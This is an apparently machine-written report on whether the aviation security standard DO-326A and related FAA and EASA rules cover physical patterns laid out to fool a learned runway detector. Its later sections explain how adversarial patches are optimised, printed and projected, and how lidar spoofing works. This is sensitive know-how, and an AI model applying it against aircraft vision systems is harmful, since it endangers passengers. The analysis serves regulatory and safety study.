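# Whether the aviation security standard DO-326A covers physical signals made to fool a learned detector

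## The airworthiness security process and the rules that rely on it

Airworthiness security is the part of aircraft certification that deals with deliberate electronic attacks that could make an aircraft unsafe to fly. Its central document, DO-326A, sets out a process that manufacturers follow to show a regulator that the risk from such attacks is acceptably low. The formal name for the threat is intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). Roughly, the term covers human action that affects an aircraft by accessing, using or disrupting its information or system interfaces without authorization, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. An interface here is a point where an aircraft system exchanges information with something outside it.

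A hypothetical airliner uses a camera to help it land. A learned detector, which is software trained on many example pictures of runways, locates the runway in each frame and sends its position to the guidance system. An attacker who knows how such software errs lays out a pattern on open ground short of the airport. On the next approach, the detector reports a runway to the side of the real one, or none at all. The camera has photographed the ground accurately, and the software has run as built. The attacker has not broken into a computer, sent a radio message or altered a file.

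It is unclear whether this attack is an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). Someone has deliberately put false information into a system the aircraft depends on, which seems to be what the process exists to prevent. But the attacker used paint or cloth, and the false information entered through a lens, so the interaction may not count as electronic. If a manufacturer reads the definition as covering this attack, it has to show the regulator a good deal of work on it. If not, the security rules require none.

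### Why security has a process of its own

Aircraft manufacturers had to show that breakdowns would not cause crashes long before hacking was a concern. In a safety assessment, engineers list the failure conditions (a dead engine, a wrong altitude on the display), grade each by the harm it could do, and show that the more harmful ones are less likely. For a catastrophic failure on a large airliner, the usual limit is about one in a billion flight hours. The method suits worn parts and honest mistakes because neither is timed to cause harm. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), the companion volume known as DO-356A, acknowledges the gap in its scope statement: "Existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption."

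A security assessment grades harm on the same scale as a safety assessment, but it considers how difficult an attack would be instead of how often a failure would occur. Under *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), which is guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), risk combines severity with the "potentiality to attack (or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking)". The security counterpart of a failure condition is a threat condition, an effect on the aircraft's safety that an attack could cause. RTCA assumes that an applicant already has a full safety programme to which the security work can attach.

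The swap also has a practical reason. Engineers can count how often pumps fail, but they have almost no successful cyberattacks to count. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft.

Suppose the makers of the runway detector test it over a great many approaches and find that it misplaces the runway once in a million. That rate describes scenes that arise from ordinary weather, light and geography. An attacker can deliberately search for a pattern that fools the detector, so an error that almost never occurs by chance could occur on every approach for as long as the pattern stays on the ground. The makers would learn more about this risk by estimating how much skill, knowledge and access the attacker needs, which is not part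 of a safety assessment.

RTCA separates airworthiness security from aviation security, which covers the safety aspects of physical attacks, and refers readers to Annex 17 of the international civil aviation convention for the latter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, makes a similar distinction in its proposal for a general security rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). Its examples of what other agencies should handle are improper maintenance, contaminated fuel and cut wire bundles, which all involve physical access to the aircraft. The person who lays out a pattern to fool a detector never comes near the aircraft, so the case does not fit clearly into either field.

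### The documents and who wrote them

RTCA, an American standards body, produced the security documents jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. RTCA worked through Special Committee 216 (SC-216) and EUROCAE through Working Group 72 (WG-72). According to RTCA's *Security* page, SC-216 dates from 26 June 2007 and the first DO-326 from 2010. Each joint document has an American and a European number, and EASA treats the two as equivalent.

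| Role | RTCA number | EUROCAE number | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process: what an applicant must do and show | DO-326A (August 2014) | ED-202A (June 2014) | DO-326B / ED-202B |
| The methods: how to do it | DO-356A (June 2018) | ED-203A (June 2018) | Change to ED-203A, listed as a draft |
| Aircraft in service | DO-355 (June 2014) | ED-204 (June 2014) | DO-355A / ED-204A |

DO-326A adds objectives to the normal activities of developing and certifying an aircraft, and specifies the data an applicant must produce to meet them. The 370-page DO-356A supplies the methods. It was written with large transport aircraft in mind but might also suit small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, and applicants can tailor it in negotiation with the authorities. DO-355 guides the design approval holder and the operator in keeping the effects of security threats within acceptable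 limits after delivery.

Some wider documents accompany these three. DO-391 covers how manufacturers, operators and others share responsibility for security, DO-392 covers handling and reporting security events, and DO-393 covers air traffic systems on the ground. ASTM International, another standards body, addresses the same threat in F3532-23, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, which draws on a companion practice for the safety assessment of small aircraft.

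RTCA and EUROCAE sell their standards, and the current European process document costs a non-member €205. Public argument about what the documents cover must therefore rely largely on their free scope statements and on what regulators have written about them.

None of these texts is law. Regulators accept them as one way to satisfy a legal requirement, and an applicant may propose another. But regulators have written the term IUEI into the requirements themselves, so its meaning affects what the law requires even of applicants who do not use DO-326A.

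### How the term entered the rules

US airworthiness security rules began with the Boeing 787. FAA's general standards for airliners did not cover the weaknesses of connected systems, so the agency used special conditions. These are rules that FAA issues for a particular design when a novel feature falls outside the general standards. The security conditions have had much the same requirements each time. The applicant must isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorized access or protect them against it, prevent malicious or inadvertent changes to anything needed for safe flight, and set up procedures to maintain the protection. FAA counted 68 of these conditions from 2013 through 2022.

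Connectivity was the concern throughout. The FAA's examples of routes into an aircraft include maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport networks, satellite links, wireless aircraft sensors and GPS data, but not cameras. These are only examples, so the omission proves little, but it suggests which routes the agency had in mind.

In December 2014 an advisory committee accepted a task from FAA to recommend a more permanent approach. Its working group of American and international experts reported in August 2016. The group proposed a short, general rule requiring applicants to protect an aircraft's equipment, systems and networks from IUEI that could harm safety. To do so, applicants would have to show that they had identified, assessed and, where necessary, mitigated the risks. Congress told FAA in 2018 to consider the recommendations.

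Europe acted first. EASA, whose staff had sat on the working group, published a proposal in February 2019 and finalized it on 1 July 2020 as Decision 2020/006/R. The decision added CS 25.1319 to the European specifications for large aeroplanes, along with matching provisions for small aeroplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers. According to the FAA, EASA adopted the group's wording directly. EASA also issued AMC 20-42, the guidance that recognizes the security documents as an acceptable means of compliance. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024), a conference paper, describes the purpose as bringing uniformity to the special conditions developed for particular aircraft types, and notes that the duty applies to equipment suppliers as well as aircraft manufacturers.

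FAA followed with its own proposal on 21 August 2024. A new section 25.1319 would require applicants to "identify and assess the security risks from all" IUEI, to mitigate those risks as necessary for safety, functionality and continued airworthiness, and to prepare instructions for maintaining the protection. Parallel text would cover engines and propellers. FAA left out small aeroplanes and rotorcraft because it considered existing rules sufficient for them. It presented the proposal as a tidier form of current practice, which fits its estimate that it would save about 170 hours and $13,498 for each special condition it no longer had to write.

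For the runway case, it matters that the proposed regulation uses the term IUEI without defining it. The FAA defines the term in the explanatory text before the regulation, citing an RTCA glossary, while EASA's guidance refers to a EUROCAE glossary for its terminology. Both regulators have in effect adopted the standards committees' definition of the threat, including its exclusions.

More than two years on, the American rule does not appear to be final. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on the commentator's blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted on 1 June that the FAA had yet to send a final text to the White House budget office for approval. In July the GAO still described it as a proposed rule, and there was no sign of a final one by early December. Meanwhile, the FAA continues to issue special conditions. The same blog reported new ones for a Honeywell modification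 of the Boeing 757-200, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) lists another set, dated 18 June, for the Dassault Falcon 900EX.

The standards have been updated faster than the rules. EUROCAE published ED-202B on 17 October 2024 (Goebel, *New Publication*, 2024), and RTCA now sells the American equivalent, DO-326B. The main changes listed in EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) are to the discussion of the security process and the analysis of design changes, which now has a questionnaire. They do not include a revised definition of the threat. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* page lists a change to the methods document as a draft with a target of September 2025.

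Applicants in Europe can buy the new edition of the process document, but the regulator's guidance still names its predecessor. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026), a notice of 30 July to the same community, states that AMC 20-42 still recognizes the "A" versions. The notice announced answers to questions that industry often asks about applying the standards, so manufacturers evidently find parts of them hard to interpret. The mismatch between editions probably makes little difference for the runway case.

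### The drone rule

The term IUEI has also spread to drones, which DO-326A was hardly written for. On 7 August 2025 the FAA published proposed rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Section 108.875 would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from IUEI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025). The firm reads the term as having the same meaning as in the airliner proposal, including malware but excluding physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

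The FAA did not require a specific standard for drones. It expected to accept one with requirements like those of the Cybersecurity Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general guide to managing cyber risk. A drone maker could therefore meet the rule without using DO-326A, but would still have to decide whether a deceptive scene is IUEI. This decision may matter more for a drone than for an airliner, because a drone has no pilot on board who could look outside and notice the detector's mistake.

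Operators would have their own duties, which are worded differently. They would have to protect their systems from "unauthorized access" and report a cybersecurity incident within 96 hours if, among other things, it led to loss of control of the drone. If a pattern on the ground sent a drone off course, that might count as loss of control. It is less clear whether the event would count as a cybersecurity incident, which is the same question the runway case raises.

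FAA sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Five days later, Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the substance was not yet public, so it was not known whether the text kept the IUEI wording. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the review was still going on at the start of December, with a statutory deadline of 7 December. The comment period that FAA reopened in January covered right of way and the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position, not security.

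### What turns on being inside the definition

If the pattern beside the runway is IUEI, the applicant has to address it at every stage of the aircraft's life. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant first assesses what needs protection, traces the paths an attacker could take, and weighs the safety consequences against the difficulty of the attack. The applicant must mitigate any unacceptable risk and reassess until the remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold varies with the aircraft. EASA gives the example of a threat condition with a "major" effect, which it might reject on a large aeroplane but accept on a large helicopter. The applicant must then show that the protection works through analysis, inspection and robustness testing and, where necessary, tests from an adversary's point of view. For the runway detector, adversarial testing would mean having people try to fool it. In the United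 States, according to GAO, FAA engineers examine the architecture and the applicant's risk assessment, approve the test plans, and review the results before the agency certifies the design.

The duties continue after delivery. The applicant writes instructions for keeping the protection effective, considers whether a reported malfunction might have been an attack, and assesses threats that nobody foresaw at certification. Where a special condition calls for action by the airline, the airline must run an aircraft network security programme, which FAA monitors. Regulators can also order repairs to aircraft already flying. In February 2026, FAA required locking features on network interfaces of certain Bombardier aircraft to keep unauthorized people off the network, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc.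 Airplanes* (2026). For a learned detector, watching for new threats could be the most demanding of these duties, because if someone discovered a way to fool it years after certification, the manufacturer would have to re-examine the design.

If the pattern is not IUEI, none of these security duties apply. The manufacturer must still show that the detector works despite glare, rain and worn markings, which the ordinary safety assessment covers, but nothing in that assessment as RTCA describes it requires anyone to consider an attacker. A careful manufacturer might test against deception anyway. The FAA could also still write a special condition for a novel feature, and it has said that it may occasionally need security special conditions even after its general rule takes effect. It would then have to notice the problem itself, one design at a time, and the general rule is meant to replace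 that case-by-case approach.

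## The wording of the definition and its revisions since 2010

Regulators took the meaning of IUEI from the standards committees, which have worded it in several ways. EUROCAE's original process document, ED-202 of December 2010, used the term "information security threat" instead. DO-326A and ED-202A introduced the term IUEI in 2014, and the committees rewrote its definition for the methods documents of 2018. FAA, EASA and ASTM have since published their own versions.

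The 2018 wording is the fullest. In DO-356A, RTCA defines IUEI as "a circumstance or event with the potential to affect the aircraft" through human action and certain unauthorized acts. The definition has six parts:

- human action, which the term itself requires to be intentional
- a lack of authorization
- one of seven acts: access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction
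- the object of the act, which is information or an interface
- examples of what the definition includes
- the exclusion clause, which removes physical attacks and some electromagnetic effects

An attack has to satisfy the first four parts of the definition and fall outside the exclusion clause. The inclusions are only examples, but they help with doubtful cases.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2023) gives a separate definition for Part-IS, the European rules on how aviation organisations manage information security. The table compares the versions but omits the seven acts because they hardly vary.

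| Version | Action | Object | Inclusions | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROCAE, ED-202 (2010) | "human action (intentional or unintentional)"; no mention of authorization | "data and/or data interfaces" | Malware, forged data, access by other systems | None in the definition |
| RTCA and EUROCAE, DO-326A / ED-202A (2014) | "human-initiated actions"; unauthorized | "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces" | Malware, "logical effects of external systems" | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |
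| RTCA, first DO-356 (2014) | "intentional unauthorized electronic interference" | None stated in the scope | Malware, forged data, access by other systems | Separate list, including physical attacks |
| RTCA, DO-356A / ED-203A (2018) | "circumstance or event" due to human action; unauthorized | "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" | Malware, forged data, "effects of external systems" | "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance" |
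| *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, F3532-23 (2023) | As in 2018 | "information or system interfaces, or both" | As in 2018 | "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbances" |
| EASA, Part-IS guidance (2023) | Deliberate "electronic activities or communications" without authorisation | Computer systems, networks or data, as examples | None | None |
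| FAA, footnote to the 2024 notice | As in 2018 | As in 2018 | Malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming" |
| FAA, preamble to the 2024 notice | As in 2018 | As in 2018 | Malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |

The RTCA and EUROCAE wording comes from their free scope statements, and the full documents may contain notes or related definitions that change its effect.

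### Human action and intent

The change from "intentional or unintentional" in 2010 to "intentional" in 2014 does not affect an attack with a false runway, because the attacker lays it out on purpose. However, a farmer's plastic sheeting that happened to resemble a runway could have met the human-action part of the 2010 definition but would fail the later one. The detector would make the same mistake whether or not the sheeting was meant to deceive, so only intent would separate a security problem from a safety problem.

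John Connolly of the engineering firm Atkins objected to this limit when EASA consulted on its rules, arguing that IUEI left out unintended interventions. EASA noted the comment and replied that the definition was in ED-202A, according to its *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020).

The 2018 revision made a smaller change that slightly favours covering the pattern. It describes the threat as a "circumstance or event" instead of the "human-initiated actions" of the 2014 text. A cloth left in a field for a week is more naturally a circumstance than an action. The *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* defines an event as an occurrence with "its origin distinct from the aeroplane", which fits a scene on the ground.

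The same revision made the chain of causes harder to follow because it refers to human action "resulting from" unauthorized access or another of the listed acts. Read literally, this wording requires someone to gain access first and then do something with it, which describes a hacker inside a network better than a person in a field. The drafters may have meant only that the access results from the human action.

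### Authorization and the listed acts

The 2010 definition covered harmful actions whether or not anyone had permitted them. The word "unauthorized", added in 2014, narrowed the definition and made it harder to apply to physical-world deception, since nobody ordinarily gives or refuses permission for what a passing camera will photograph.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority told EASA that the term left out attacks by insiders and through compromised accounts, where the access might count as authorized. It proposed, among other remedies, stating that the definition assumes "any malicious interaction is unauthorised", whatever the method of attack. That would have settled whether the runway pattern was unauthorized, if the pattern counted as an interaction. EASA did not accept the comment and referred to the earlier discussion in the American working group's report. This left the wording unchanged,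 but does not show that EASA disagreed that any malicious interaction is unauthorized.

The seven acts stayed the same from 2010 through 2018. They resemble those in the standard description of information security. *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights* (Martini, 2024), a set of training slides by an EASA cybersecurity expert, quotes that description from EUROCAE's glossary. It covers defending information from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, modification and similar acts, which fits information that somebody already holds and wants to protect.

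The list does not include deception. Connolly put it first among the things a cyberattack could do to an aircraft: "deceive, deny, destroy, degrade and/or disrupt". EASA noted this comment too, and pointed to its separate proposal on organisations. The listed acts closest to the runway pattern are probably unauthorized "use" of the camera as a way into the system and "modification" of the information that reaches the guidance system. Both readings are possible, but most people would not describe laying a cloth on the ground in either way.

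The Part-IS definition replaces the list with a set of purposes, one of which is to "disrupt normal operations". The person laying the cloth would have that purpose, but laying cloth is not an electronic activity. If the attacker showed the same pattern on a large outdoor screen, the activity would be electronic and the case for coverage would be stronger. Because the definition depends on the attacker's equipment, it can treat these two attacks differently even though the camera would receive much the same picture and the effect on the aircraft would be the same.

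### Information and interfaces

The object of the definition has changed more than any other part. In 2010 it was "data and/or data interfaces". In 2014 the committees added "electronic" before both information and interfaces, which gave a manufacturer a fairly good argument for leaving out the runway pattern. The scene becomes electronic information only when the camera converts light into an image, after the attacker has finished. On this reading, the attacker changes a field, and the aircraft's electronic record of that field is accurate.

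The 2018 definition removed both uses of "electronic". Of all the revisions, this one probably did the most to let the definition cover physical-world deception, because "information" can take other forms. The glossary's description of information security, as Martini quotes it, applies "regardless of the form the data may take (electronic, physical, etc.)", so markings on the ground could arguably count as information in physical form. This argument is only suggestive, because airworthiness security is narrower than information security in general.

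Relying on the deletion is difficult because "electronic" is still in the name of the threat, and a manufacturer could say that the name limits the definition. If the definition controls and the name is just a label, then accidental human actions also count as IUEI, because the 2018 definition doesn't contain "intentional" either. Almost nobody in the field seems to want that result. A reader who relied on the name to keep "intentional" but not "electronic" would need some further reason.

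If "electronic" still applies, it now describes the interaction rather than the information or the interface. This makes a printed pattern easier to include than it was under the 2014 wording, because the pattern's interaction with a digital camera is partly electronic even though the pattern itself is not.

ASTM changed the object only slightly, replacing "and/or" with "or both" and shortening "aircraft system interfaces" to "system interfaces". The shorter phrase could include an interface on equipment outside the aircraft, but the whole practice concerns aircraft systems, so the change seems stylistic. Neither wording makes clear whether a camera's lens is an interface.

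### What the definition expressly includes

The definition has not always included forged data. EUROCAE included it in 2010, but the joint process documents omitted it in 2014. RTCA's first methods document restored it seven weeks later. EUROCAE's methods document, ED-203, followed the process documents in omitting it in September 2015, so the American and European methods documents differed until the 2018 revision included it in both.

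Of the items the definition includes, "forged data" comes closest to deception, though it most naturally refers to false messages or files. The runway camera's frames are genuine pictures of a misleading scene, so the phrase does not describe them exactly. It still helps the case for coverage, because it means an attacker can create false information outside the aircraft and remain within the definition.

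Neither version in the FAA's notice mentions forged data. This does not exclude it, because both versions list malware and external systems as things the definition "includes", without suggesting that the list is complete. But someone arguing that the American rule covers a deceptive scene cannot cite the mention of forged data, which is the most useful phrase in the 2018 text for that argument.

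The wording on external systems has broadened more steadily. The 2010 definition included "access by other systems to aircraft systems", which suggests a connection. The 2014 version included "logical effects", roughly those that work through data and software rather than physical force. In 2018 the committees removed "logical", so on its face the phrase now includes any effect of an external system on an aircraft system.

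With this change, the definition fits some deceptions better than others. A screen or projector that displays a false runway is a system outside the aircraft that affects the detector, but a painted cloth is hard to call a system. Crowell & Moring, explaining the term in the proposed drone rule, gives software supply-chain attacks as its example of an effect of external systems. So at least one professional reader still understands the phrase in its older, logical sense, even though the word "logical" has been removed.

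### The exclusion clause

ED-202's definition had no exclusion clause. The document placed physical security outside its scope as "an external dependency", meaning that airworthiness security relies on physical protection but does not provide it. The 2014 revision added a clause to the definition that excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. This narrowed the definition, though how much depends on what counts as a physical attack.

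RTCA's scope statement for DO-326A separately lists matters the document does not address, beginning with "physical attacks on the aircraft (or ground element)". Under that wording, a physical attack is an attack on an object. A cloth on open ground damages neither the aircraft nor any airport equipment, so it would seem to fall outside the exclusion. Painting over the markings of the real runway would be closer to an excluded attack, if a runway counts as a ground element. EUROCAE's scope statement for ED-202A lacks the list, even though EUROCAE's *Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Framework Guidance* (2015) describes ED-202A and DO-326A as having the same technical contents.

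In 2018 "electromagnetic jamming" became "electromagnetic disturbance". Jamming stops a receiver from using a real signal, while a disturbance could be almost any unwanted effect. Visible light is electromagnetic, so the newer wording might exclude a laser aimed at the camera. It might even exclude the light reflected from a deceptive pattern, though that reading is a stretch. For physical-world deception, this change narrows the definition, while the changes to the object widen it.

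The FAA went back to "jamming", which is more favourable to coverage, but its two versions differ on physical attacks. The preamble excludes physical attacks "or" jamming, which leaves physical attacks with their ordinary meaning. The footnote excludes physical attacks "such as" jamming. Jamming can be done from miles away, so if it is a physical attack, physical attacks need not involve contact with the aircraft. A pattern on the ground could then also count as a physical attack and be excluded. The footnote gives its definition "for purposes of this rulemaking", while the preamble explains what the regulatory term means, so it is unclear which should prevail.

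EUROCAE's *Guidance on Security Event Management* (2022), known as ED-206, repeats the 2018 definition but adds an exclusion for "attacks with physical means", which on a plain reading includes paint and cloth. That exclusion applies only to ED-206, which concerns how organisations handle security events, but it shows how easily the idea of a physical attack can shift from the thing attacked to the tools used.

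### What the drafters may have meant

There is little evidence that the committees meant the 2018 text to cover more than hacking, although they deleted "electronic" and "logical" and restored the mention of forged data. ED-202A has an appendix on its background and its differences from the 2010 edition, but that appendix predates the 2018 changes. RTCA's scope statement for DO-356A gives no reasons for them.

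Some of the variation looks like ordinary editing. RTCA published DO-326A on 6 August 2014 and the first DO-356 on 23 September, with "interaction" in one and "interference" in the other. In 2010, EUROCAE defined the threat in terms of "data and/or data interfaces", but the same document's statement of purpose referred to "information or information system interfaces". EUROCAE apparently saw little difference between the phrases, so the move from "data" to "information" may be less significant than it looks.

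The committees may have widened the exclusion from jamming to disturbance in 2018 to offset their removal of the word "logical". Removing that word alone would have extended the definition to the physical effects of outside equipment, such as interference from a powerful transmitter, and the wider exclusion would remove those effects again. If so, the committees were deciding how the definition should treat radio interference and probably had no view about cameras. This is a guess, but it explains both changes without assuming that anyone was thinking about learned detectors.

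The shared glossary did not resolve the differences. EUROCAE announced in 2015 that it would be the "centralized and normative" source of terms, but the *Aeronautical Information System Security Glossary* (EUROCAE, 2015) describes itself as assistance to users. The revised *Aeronautical Information System Security Glossary* (EUROCAE, 2021) says it provides "updated meanings". But the entry for airworthiness security that Martini quoted in December 2024 is the 2010 sentence with the new term inserted. It describes protection from *intentional* interaction but then includes human action that is "intentional or unintentional".

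EUROCAE and the FAA cite glossaries for different versions of the definition. EUROCAE cites the shared glossary for the 2018 wording, which includes forged data and electromagnetic disturbance. The FAA cites page 24 of an RTCA glossary for the definition in its footnote, which includes neither. They may have used different editions, or the FAA may have shortened the entry.

European applicants have to work with more than one version of the definition at once, because EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020), which introduced AMC 20-42, accepts both ED-202A and ED-203A. The differences hardly matter for an attack through a maintenance laptop. For the runway pattern, a manufacturer could cite "electronic information" in ED-202A to exclude it, and an official could cite "forged data" in ED-203A to include it. EASA's guidance does not specify which definition takes priority.

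The new process document, ED-202B, may have aligned the definitions, but EUROCAE's public summary uses the term IUEI without defining it, so it is unclear whether the document keeps the 2014 wording or adopts that of 2018. The difference would matter in practice once regulators recognize the new edition. If ED-202B uses the 2018 wording, a manufacturer can no longer argue that the attacker touched no "electronic information", but could argue that the pattern is an electromagnetic disturbance.

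## How a physical scene can be made to fool a learned detector

Whether a pattern on the ground interferes with an aircraft's information depends partly on where that information becomes false between the camera's lens and the guidance system. With a learned detector, it can become false at the last step, because of how the detector turns an image into a decision.

### From an image to a decision

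A digital camera records a scene as a grid of numbers, usually three for each point in the picture. A learned detector puts these numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training program sets the multipliers, called weights, by adjusting them until the detector's outputs match the labels on a set of example images. For each part of a new image, the trained detector produces a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how strongly that part resembles the object it was trained to find. If the threshold for detection is 0.5, a runway detector reports a runway at a score of 0.51 but not at 0.49.

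In a landing system, other software uses the runway's position in the image to work out where the aircraft is and how to steer it, so an error in the detector's score or box can affect the flight path. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a set of images and tests for such systems, cites a design for landing an airliner that relies on YOLOv11, from a widely used family of detectors.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) lists five things that determine the output of this kind of detector: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished detector, and the image. The first four do not change in flight, so the same image always gives the same output. This helps both a regulator, who can test the detector knowing that it will behave the same way later, and an attacker, who can try out patterns on a copy.

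The same engineers compare a camera with a radar. Every step of a radar detection follows from known physics, so an engineer can model it from first principles. Nobody can write down the rule a trained network uses to recognize a runway in a camera image, so testers run the network on many images and count its mistakes. There are far too many possible images to test them all.

### Why chosen changes do more than random ones

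Suppose, for simplicity, that a detector multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score. A colour image 256 pixels wide and 256 high contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose each number can range from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.0025 or −0.0025. An attacker lowers each number that has a positive weight by 0.004 and raises the others by the same amount. Each change is about one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, which nobody would see. But every change lowers the total, so it falls by almost 2. With the usual conversion, this lowers a score of 0.73 to 0.28, below a threshold of 0.5.

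Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the total by about 0.004, which is 1/450 as far as the chosen changes move it. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave much like one when the changes are small.

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, a paper on certifying the outputs of such networks in aerospace, give the standard definition of resistance to this effect. A network $N$ is locally robust at an image $x_0$ if

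$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max N(x)=\arg\max N(x_0)\quad\text{for every } x$$

Here $N(x)$ is the list of scores, one per category, for an image $x$, and $\arg\max$ picks the category with the highest score. The expression on the left is the largest change to any single number in the image, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. The definition requires that no change within the limit alters which category is picked.

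Few networks meet this standard, so researchers also use a less strict measure, the share of random changes within the limit that leave the network's answer the same. Katz and colleagues explain that this measure suits a field where regulators accept a very small chance of failure. But the detector in the example would score almost perfectly on it and still fail the strict standard.

Neither measure fits a cloth on the ground very well. Both allow a slight change to every pixel value in the image, whereas a cloth changes a few values greatly and leaves the rest unchanged. A network could pass the strict test on every image its makers tried and still misread a scene containing the cloth.

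*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first showing, in 2013, that imperceptible changes to an image could make a network confidently mislabel it. Other researchers then went from editing image files to making physical objects, including eyeglass frames, stickers for stop signs and cardboard patches that hid people from a person detector. Aviation researchers were already considering the problem by 2020, when *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* described a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images of 8 by 16 pixels. The designers thought such a small input might make the network harder to fool. This agrees with the arithmetic above, because an attacker would have far fewer numbers to change.

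### Finding a pattern that works from many views

An attacker who edits an image file knows exactly which numbers the detector will receive. Someone who lays a pattern on the ground doesn't, because the camera will see it from different places and in different light. The usual answer is to look for a pattern that works well on average:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,s\big(A(x,P,t)\big)\,\big]$$

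- $P$ is a candidate pattern, described by the colour at each point.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of patterns the attacker could actually make, given the size of the surface and the colours a printer can produce.
- $x$ is an image of the scene without the pattern.
- $t$ is a set of viewing conditions: viewpoint, distance and lighting.
- $A(x,P,t)$ is the image with the pattern drawn in as it would look under those conditions.
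- $s$ is the detector's score for the real object.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is the average over many images and conditions.
- $\arg\min$ selects the pattern with the lowest average, which is $P^{*}$.

A computer estimates the average score from a sample, works out which small adjustment to the pattern would lower it, makes the adjustment and repeats this thousands of times. The detector itself doesn't change. To make a detector report something that isn't there, the attacker would raise the score instead of lowering it. To shift a runway's reported position sideways, the attacker would instead minimize the distance between the reported position and the desired false one.

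Published versions differ mainly in how they keep the pattern realistic. Du and colleagues added penalties for abrupt colour changes and for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could produce, and limited the search to those. They also removed detail too fine for the camera to resolve from the air.

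A pattern made to work across many objects and views is less effective than one fitted to a single image. Shrestha and colleagues measured this difference on a network that marks which pixels of an overhead image belong to a vehicle. When they fitted a printable decal to one image, the network lost 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the decal covered. When a single decal had to work for every vehicle and view, the network lost 3%. An attack on one runway falls between these cases, because the runway and approach path are known in advance but the pattern would have to keep working as the aircraft came closer.

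The attacker also needs to know something about the detector. Du and colleagues assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of it, which is realistic if the manufacturer used published software or somebody has taken a unit apart. Other methods need only the detector's outputs. A pattern made for one detector may also work on another, though unreliably, as the infrared results below show.

### Four routes to a false output

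The formula describes patterns placed in a scene, but researchers have studied several other ways to make a detector err. These methods differ in what the attacker changes.

| Route | What the attacker changes | What the sensor measures | Access to a data path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects or patterns in the scene | Surfaces and objects | The altered scene, correctly | Not needed |
| Light or heat projected into the scene | The light or heat coming from a surface | The altered scene, correctly | Not needed |
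| Signals sent into the sensor | The energy arriving at the receiver | The attacker's signal, as if it came from the scene | Not needed |
| Changes after digitisation | Stored or transmitted numbers | The real scene, correctly, before the change | Needed |

The attacker can add an object to the scene, such as the cloth near the runway, without touching the thing the detector is looking for. Du and colleagues tested strips laid on the ground around a car as well as patches on its roof, and pointed out that a driver could park inside the pattern.

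Projected light can fool a learned detector as printed patches do, but it leaves nothing behind. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists both as threats to the cameras of electric air taxis. Some projections use infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record. Researchers have used light bulbs and heated fabric against heat-sensing cameras.

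Sending signals into the sensor works best on sensors that emit energy and detect its return. Lidar, for example, measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes how an attacker's laser can overpower the receiver and insert points where there is no object. This is spoofing in much the same sense as sending a false satellite navigation signal. The distinction between this method and projected light is blurry, because a beam aimed at the road changes the scene, but the same beam aimed into the lens is closer to a signal sent into the sensor.

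Only changes made after digitisation require access to a data path. Du and colleagues note that these attacks assume full access to the images, and consider them useful mainly for generating examples to train better detectors. This route also most resembles ordinary hacking, and airworthiness security has well-developed controls for it.

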